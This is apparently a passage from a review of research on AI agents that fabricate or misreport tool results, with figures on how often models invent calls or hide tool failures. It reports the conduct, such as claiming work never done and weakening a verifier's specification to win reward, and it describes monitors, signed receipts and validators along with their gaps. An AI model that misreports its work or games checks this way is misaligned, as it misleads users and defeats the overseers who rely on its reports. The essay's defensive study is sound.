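| Trained to reason, then call tools | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

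Both versions were trained with the same data, reward and settings, so Yin and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the reasoning step. But the reasoning version also learned much more from its training, as its reward shows, so part of the gap may come from how far training changed the model. Training on school math problems without tools also raised both failure rates. The model's general ability to follow instructions fell by less than three points, too little to explain the change.

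Qwen3, a newer model family, allows a cleaner comparison because users can switch its reasoning on or off without changing the weights. When no tools were available, the 8B and 32B models failed in about 4% to 5% of cases without reasoning and 5% to 9% with it. For the 8B model, the difference was about four requests out of 296 and could be chance. When an irrelevant tool was available, turning reasoning on raised the 8B model's failure rate from 36.2% to 56.8%, but the 32B model's only from 46.6% to 50.7%.

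The newer models are therefore much better at admitting that they have no tools, but an irrelevant tool still often misleads them. The second test also counts an attempt to use the wrong tool as a failure, even if the model invents no result. A normal harness would return an error or a real calculation and give the model another chance, so these rates don't directly measure how often users would get false reports.

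Agents that have suitable tools can still claim work they didn't do. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers by AI research agents, cites a 2026 evaluation that found 114 integrity failures. Most involved work that the agent claimed but never did, or numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence. The study also cites MLR-Bench, an earlier benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases its developers inspected.

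Yin and colleagues tried two remedies on their reasoning-trained model. Instructing it not to use tools outside the prompt lowered the failure rate with no tools only from 90.2% to 87.5%. They also tried direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to prefer the better one. In some pairs, the better response admitted that a tool was missing instead of inventing its output, and in others it used an available tool instead of refusing. This training cut the failure rate to 55.8%, but the reward on ordinary tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

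They also tested whether a simple classifier could detect invented tool use from the activations in the later layers of a model trained on math. It told invented tool use from correct behavior about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, which is too weak for a practical detector.

### Calls that return nothing usable

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* measures what a model reports after it calls a tool and gets back an error or an unreadable value. Each of the 1,024 test items asks for an exact value, such as the balance of a fictional bank account, that only one tool can supply. The harness forces a call on the first turn and returns the same useless reply each time the model retries. The main results come from Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 688 items where the value clearly falls within the tool's stated purpose.

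A response counts as dishonest if it gives a value without a warning or refuses for a made-up reason, such as a policy against sharing balances. When the model was prompted to base its answer on the tool's value, 14.1% of responses were dishonest. The rate depended mostly on whether the status field in the tool's reply showed the failure.

| What the tool returned | Status field | Dishonest responses |
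|---|---|---|
| Server error | error | 0.0% |
| Timeout | error | 0.0% |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |
| Unreadable characters | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated information | ok | 18.6% |
| A reply without the necessary field | ok | 14.0% |
| No data | ok | 8.1% |
| A reply that breaks off before the value | ok | 3.5% |

Some responses counted as fabrications invent nothing. "The current balance is #Zx!!" counts because it presents an unreadable value as the answer, but a user would notice that something was wrong. An invented balance of $4,182.30 is more dangerous, and the overall fabrication rate includes both kinds of response.

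The harness could use this pattern by checking each reply for redacted, empty or malformed values and, if it finds any, changing the status to an error before the model sees the reply. The study proposes this but doesn't test it.

The paper also tests changes to the prompt. None of the nine production agent frameworks it audited included instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails. With the prompt from one of them, CrewAI, 24.7% of responses were dishonest. With the original prompt, the rate was 14.1%. It fell to 4.5% when an instruction to check the tool's value replaced the instruction to rely on it, and to 6.5% when the prompt included both.

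The best remedy required the model to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` on a line before its answer, so that it had something to write when the tool had failed. With this line, only 0.87% of responses were dishonest. In an item-by-item comparison, 92 responses improved and one got worse. With CrewAI's prompt, the same addition cut the rate of dishonest responses from 28.3% to 6.1% on the held-out half of the domains.

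A harness could also check for the line automatically and reject any response that leaves it out. More than 99.6% of responses marked FAILED were honest, while almost half of those without the line contained a fabrication. However, every tool reply in the benchmark was useless, so a model that always wrote FAILED would look perfect. A test for real use should also count how often the model rejects a good result.

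### Incomplete data that looks complete

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) studied longer tasks in which an agent can often work around a failure. Their agents have eight tools for working with files, databases and a local web server, and each of the 30 tasks has an alternative route to the answer. The harness introduces one of nine faults, such as a locked database, a denied permission or a reply missing some of the data. Claude Opus 5.5 then compares the final answer with the correct one.

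| Agent | Fabricated | Correct | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 67.6% | 26.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 33.0% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 18.9% | 55.2% |

"Fabricated" here covers any wrong or unsupported value that the agent states as fact, not only invented tool results. In one example, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table. The agent added up only numbers the tool had returned and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750.

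Agents fabricated answers most often after receiving incomplete data, at 38.3%, compared with 15.3% when the operating system denied permission to read a file. Even DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 27.2% of the runs with incomplete data. To check that the reply's content was responsible, Kaynar and colleagues inserted different replies at the same point in the same tasks. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after incomplete data, 19.8% after an empty result and 16.0% after a clear statement that the data was unavailable.

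Clear errors eliminated false answers in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, but not here, probably because a longer task gives the agent other data to build an answer from, while a request for one bank balance does not. Missing data was also much more harmful here. In the bank-balance tests, the tool's reply broke off before the requested value, so the model could see that the value was absent, whereas a sales table with half its rows missing has no visible gap.

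Kaynar and colleagues call the agent's mistake "silent ingestion", meaning that it immediately accepts faulty data without questioning it. They found that agents fabricated in 20.7% of runs when they retried a visibly failing call at most once, and in 7.0% when they retried it three times or more. This difference doesn't show that retrying makes agents more honest, because the low-retry group includes every run with an incomplete reply, which never looks like a failed call. When the tool denied access outright, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

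Written reasoning reduced fabrication. When Kaynar and colleagues removed it, correct answers stayed at about 46%, but fabricated ones rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. This seems to conflict with *The Reasoning Trap*, where reasoning increased fabrication. The results may differ because an agent can examine a suspicious table, but an agent with no tool has no result to check. The largest increases in *The Reasoning Trap* also came from training, which changes more of a model's behavior than whether it reasons before acting.

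An instruction to be honest about missing data cut fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7%. It helped mostly with explicit errors and did nothing for incomplete data, because an agent can't report a gap it hasn't noticed.

Sometimes the tool's wording hides the fact that results are missing. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes a production research agent searching an archive with 4,772 matching documents. Its search tool could return only 20, and the tool's reply began "Found 20 document(s)". The agent had no way to detect the other 4,752. This should be fixed in the tool, which could report the total number of matches and its own limit.

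### Misreporting a real result

A model can also misreport a tool's reply that is complete and correct. In *ToolHACE*, Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) collected errors of this kind from four open-weight models, the largest with 26 billion parameters. They took 2,500 conversations that included a tool's reply, removed the final answer and had each model write a new one. Language-model judges identified 2,155 of the 9,163 usable answers as faulty, or about 24%. The final judge reviewed only a sample of the cases on which the first two disagreed, so the true share may be higher.

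| Type of error | Share of faulty answers | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out information the user needed | 32.7% | 7.7% |
| Adds a claim that the tool's reply doesn't support | 29.8% | 7.0% |
| Mentions an action that no available tool can perform | 23.3% | 5.5% |
| Contradicts the tool's reply | 14.2% | 3.3% |

Direct contradictions were the least common. An added claim may be true if the model knows it from training, but the user can't tell that it didn't come from the tool. Impossible actions include offers as well as false reports. For example, a model with no booking tool might offer to book a table or say that it has already booked one.

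Ivanov and colleagues then tested automatic detectors on a larger collection, which also includes many artificial errors. Kimi 2.6, a general-purpose model given only instructions, reached an average F1 score of 65.9% at recognizing faulty and correct answers. A 2-billion-parameter model reached 95.4% when trained on ToolHACE, and 72.0% when trained instead on errors in answers based on retrieved documents. Similar procedures produced the training and test examples in ToolHACE, so the 95.4% score probably overstates how well that detector would do elsewhere. Finding the exact words at fault was harder, and the best detector scored 79.0%.

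### Requiring a call before an answer

Rejecting any answer given before a tool has run is a simple safeguard for tasks that always need a tool, but it forces needless calls on other tasks. When no suitable tool exists, the harness must still accept an honest refusal, or the rule will lead the model to call an irrelevant tool.

The rule checks only that a call took place. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* forced a call in every episode, and 14.1% of the responses were still dishonest. A stricter version would match the claim to the tool, so an answer reporting a test run would need a logged call to the code interpreter. The harness would then have to recognize such claims in ordinary prose.

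### Comparing the answer with the log

A harness can also check whether the values in an answer appear in the tool outputs, as Gurram's monitor does with numbers. The monitor also intervenes at the second tool error. With GPT-4o-mini, it withheld answers on 33.5% of 600 tasks, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%.

Withholding answers at random would also reduce that share. If a proportion $w$ of answers are wrong and the harness withholds a proportion $a$ at random, the expected share of tasks with a wrong answer is

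$$w(1-a) = 0.558 \times (1 - 0.335) = 0.371$$

The monitor's choice of which answers to withhold therefore accounts for only about 4 of the 23 points. This advantage disappeared when Gurram rescored the runs by what the tools should have returned. On the 475 tasks he could check this way, the monitor withheld 186 answers. The agent without the monitor got 100 of those 186 tasks wrong, fewer than the 130 expected if the tasks had been chosen at random. With the monitor, the number of correct answers fell from 144 to 41, though some of this drop may reflect differences between runs.

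Most of the monitor's benefit came from the rule about tool errors. The number check performed poorly, partly because it flagged list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported values. The monitor takes about 7 microseconds per episode, compared with 3.6 seconds for the model, so its main drawback is that it withholds some correct answers from users.

Kaynar and colleagues built a more careful version. Their code extracts the main values from the answer and searches for them in the tool replies. For a sum, average or count, it repeats the calculation using the retrieved rows. If a check fails, the harness sends the agent a description of the problem and lets it revise the answer once, so the agent can still give a correct answer after a false alarm. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also monitors the agent's steps after an error and checks that the answer addresses the original question.

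Together, these checks raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabricated ones from 17.3% to 10.8%. The supervising model averaged 6.4 calls per run, in addition to the agent's own 11 steps. Checking the values with code worked better than asking a language model. An early version asked a model whether the answer was fabricated, and of its 118 rejections, 39 were of correct answers and 46 were of wrong ones.

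The code rejects an answer only if none of its main values appears in the log, so an answer that mixes real and invented values can pass. On incomplete data, the checks reduced fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. A total based on half the rows can pass because it matches the rows in the log.

### Signed receipts

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, adds a signed receipt for every call. The receipt contains an ID, the tool's name, the time, the number of results and selected facts, such as the senders of emails. It also contains hashes of the input and output, which are short codes that change if the data changes. The harness signs the receipt with a secret key $K$ that the model never sees:

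$$\text{signature} = \mathrm{HMAC}_K\big(\text{ID},\ \text{tool},\ H(\text{input}),\ H(\text{output}),\ \text{time}\big)$$

HMAC is a standard signing method in which only someone with the key can produce a valid signature, and $H$ is the hash function. The model receives the tool's output and the receipt's ID, and must label each claim in its answer with the receipt that supports it. An unknown ID indicates that the call never ran. If the receipt records three emails and the answer mentions five, the harness flags the answer.

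The comparison with the log provides most of the protection here. The harness stores the receipts, so a model that can only write text couldn't alter them even if they were unsigned. Signatures are more useful when an auditor has to trust a log that other parties have handled. Basu lists the number of results among the protected fields, but the signature formula leaves it out, along with the selected facts. An auditor should therefore recompute both from the original output.

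Basu tested the method on 1,800 sample responses, 1,200 of which contained an inserted error. It caught 94.2% of made-up tool calls, 91.3% of false claims that a tool had found nothing, 89.1% of wrong facts and 87.6% of wrong counts. It wrongly flagged 4% of the correct responses and added about 12 milliseconds per response. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic alternative, can take minutes per query. They show that a particular model produced the text, but not whether the model invented the result.

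The inserted errors may be easier to catch than real ones, because each made-up call cited an ID that didn't exist, whereas a model could describe an imaginary search without citing anything. The models followed the labeling instructions only 85% to 92% of the time, and the method treats unlabeled responses as unsupported.

False alarms matter more when errors are rare. The method caught 91% of errors across all types. If 100 of 1,000 responses contain an error, it would flag 91 of them and 36 correct responses. If only 10 contain an error, it would flag about 9 of them and 40 correct responses. A valid receipt also doesn't mean the tool's output is right or complete, since the search that returned 20 of 4,772 documents would get one too.

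### Scoring from the environment's own record

In testing and training, the developer often knows what should have happened and can score the agent against it. Gurram's validator checks whether the right tools ran with the right arguments, whether any changes to stored data were correct, and whether the values in the answer match the correct tool results. An answer must pass every check that applies, so an invented temperature fails, as does a false claim to have booked an appointment.

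The validator disagreed with the majority of three human annotators on 18 of 85 episodes. Gurram checked those 18 against the correct tool results, which supported the validator in 16 cases and the annotators in none. The other two were unclear. The annotators had seen only a description of each task, so they couldn't tell whether the details in an answer were real.

This accuracy requires the correct result to be available, which usually means the tools must give the same output when the developer runs them again. Gurram also wrote a separate parser for each of 38 question templates, because the benchmark's stored list of correct calls contradicted the question in 360 of 945 tasks.

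The reward that Ma and colleagues use in training comes from the program verifier's results, but a model might tamper with what the verifier checks. It could weaken the specification until almost any program satisfies it, or tell the verifier to assume the very thing that needs proof. An audit looks for both, and the score of a submission is

$$s = \Omega - \mathbb{1}[\text{specification changed}] - 3\,\mathbb{1}[\text{proof assumed}] + 2\,\mathbb{1}[\text{honestly verified}]$$

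Here $\Omega$ is the weighted share of the required proof steps that the program completes, from 0 to 1. Each indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. An honest, complete proof scores at least 2. Changing the specification gives at most 0, and assuming the proof gives at most −2, which is worse than the −1.5 for submitting nothing.

With this reward and a second model to help with proofs, the agent completed and verified 93.5% of held-out programming tasks on one benchmark, up from 66.1%. But the reward depends only on the submitted program and the agent's actions, not on what the agent tells the user, so a model could submit a partial proof and describe it as complete without being penalized for the false claim. To discourage that, the reward would also have to depend on whether the final message matches the record, which Gurram's validator checks.
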